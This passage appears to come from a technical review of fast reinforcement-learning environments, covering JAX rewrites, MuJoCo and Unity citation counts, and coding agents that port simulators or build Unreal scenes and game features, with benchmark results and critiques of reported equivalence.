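Ease of use doesn't seem to decide which engine researchers choose. In September 2023, the group counted 3,541 machine-learning publications that cited MuJoCo and 528 that cited the paper on Unity's ML-Agents toolkit. MuJoCo had a six-year head start, but the review also describes it as hard to start using. The group counted 163 citations of ML-Agents in 2022 and 145 in 2023. If it collected both figures that September, the 2023 count covers only about eight months, and interest was probably still growing.

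The review is now partly out of date. It came before Unreal-MAP and SPEAR, and it mentions Unreal only briefly, among the engines it left out.

### The work of writing a fast environment

Fast environments also take work to develop. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, 2026) estimate that rewriting a complex environment for speed has traditionally taken months of specialised engineering. Brax, Pgx, JaxMARL and Craftax each needed this work, and each covers its own set of games or physics problems. A researcher with a new task can reuse little of their game logic, whereas an Unreal user can often add new rules to an existing map.

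JAX restricts how a developer can write the rules. Its arrays have a fixed size, so the developer has to set in advance the maximum number of units, items or projectiles in a world, and every world reserves memory for that maximum. JAX also handles branches differently from an ordinary program, which checks whether a unit is attacking or moving and runs only the relevant code. When JAX runs thousands of worlds together, different worlds may need different branches, so it generally computes every branch for every world and keeps the result that applies. A game with many special cases therefore wastes much of its computation.

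Rewriting a simulator can take a lot of code. The original Pokémon battle simulator has about 100,000 lines and runs as a server that players connect to. The JAX version by Karten and colleagues has 55,000 lines, including a single switch statement that selects among 1,370 move effects. A rewrite can also be longer than the original if it has to replace a physics engine. The original code for Half-Cheetah, a running task for a simulated two-legged robot, is only 245 lines long because MuJoCo computes the mechanics. The rewrite needed 1,200 lines because it had to include the joint motion and ground contact.

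### Coding agents and fast environments

Karten and colleagues had an AI coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash write all of this code, while people wrote the instructions and designed the tests. The agent translated and tested one component at a time, tested how the components worked together, and then ran the same actions in the old and new versions and compared every step. The group then trained policies in each version and ran them in the other, a check that Rutherford and colleagues didn't report for SMAX.

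| Environment | Original | Rewrite | Speed-up in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battles | About 100,000 lines of TypeScript | 55,000 lines of JAX | 22,000 times |
| Pong | 225 lines of C, already optimised | 318 lines of JAX | 42 times |
| Pokémon card game | Python version of rules collected from the web | 4,200 lines of JAX | 6.6 times |
| Game Boy emulator | About 26,000 lines | 2,500 lines of Rust | 1.5 times |

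The first speed-up is so large partly because the original was a slow server. The emulator gained little because it has to reproduce the console's hardware cycle by cycle. That work is sequential and runs poorly on a graphics card, so the agent wrote the emulator for ordinary processors. In a test of simulation speed alone, the agent's new Half-Cheetah ran 4% faster than Google's MJX, which specialists had optimised.

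The agent needed the layered tests to get Half-Cheetah right. When it could only compare whole episodes, it still had no correct version after 42 attempts. One of the bugs was a force with the wrong sign, and the agent kept rewriting unrelated code because it couldn't tell where the error came from. With tests of individual components, it finished in five attempts.

The group reports that all five rewrites are equivalent to their originals, but its own figures cast doubt on Half-Cheetah. Its test for this task requires the two versions' average scores to differ by less than 100 points. Policies trained in the new version scored 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version, a gap of 107, which fails the test. Scores also vary widely between training runs, so this doesn't prove that the physics is wrong. Still, the evidence of equivalence is weakest for the only physics task, the kind that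 game engines are supposed to be good at.

None of the five is a cooperative team task, though the Pokémon games have two players. Karten and colleagues expect their method to work best when a game has clear modules, repeatable outcomes and a state of fixed size. Grid worlds usually have all three, but a battle in Unreal is a harder case because the number of missiles and pieces of debris keeps changing.

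### Coding agents inside engines

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes an agent that builds Unreal scenes from a written request, a sketch or a photograph. The agent places objects from the earlier SimWorld simulator, checks for collisions and floating objects, and uses a vision-language model to critique screenshots of the result. It then chooses a start and a goal connected by a walkable path, and exports the scene as a training environment with the standard reset and step functions.

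With only general coding ability, the agent scored 0.16 out of 1 for scene quality. Purpose-built tools for placing and editing objects raised this to 0.45, and the checking loop added another 0.10. The test used nine scenes, and an AI model did part of the scoring, so small differences mean little. But the gain from the tools is large and fits Roberts and colleagues' complaint that much of Unreal is hard for a text-based assistant to reach.

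The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.75 to 0.79 overall, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on how well the scenes fitted the request. The group states that its collision-free rate was at least 98% for every kind of request, but the published results show 86% for requests that included an image. A person would therefore still have to inspect the scenes. The training experiments concern navigation, so they don't show whether the agent can build a good task for a team.

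Writing game rules inside an engine is harder to automate. For *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed working features from nine existing Unreal projects and asked coding agents to rewrite them from a description. The original features had a median length of 389 lines. The group checked the new code with hidden tests in a live game session. The best of 11 combinations of model and software solved 46.4% of the 110 tasks, and 43 tasks were not solved by any combination.

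Many errors appeared only while the game was running, for example when code tried to use part of the engine before it had started, or called an object that no longer existed. These errors matter especially in reinforcement learning, which creates and destroys objects in every episode. Another 64 solutions passed every test in a single copy of the world but failed when a second player's computer had to show the same state. A MARL simulator with one shared world doesn't need to keep computers in sync, so the benchmark is probably harder than a typical research task. Coding models have also improved since the group published its results in July 2026, so the 46.4% is probably already too low.

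The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists systems that try to build a complete game. UniGen plans a Unity game, writes its code, attaches the code to objects and debugs the result. AutoUE does similar work in Unreal, then tests the game with an automated player. Karten and colleagues' agent had an original game to compare its output with, but these systems do not, so it is harder to check automatically that their rules are right.
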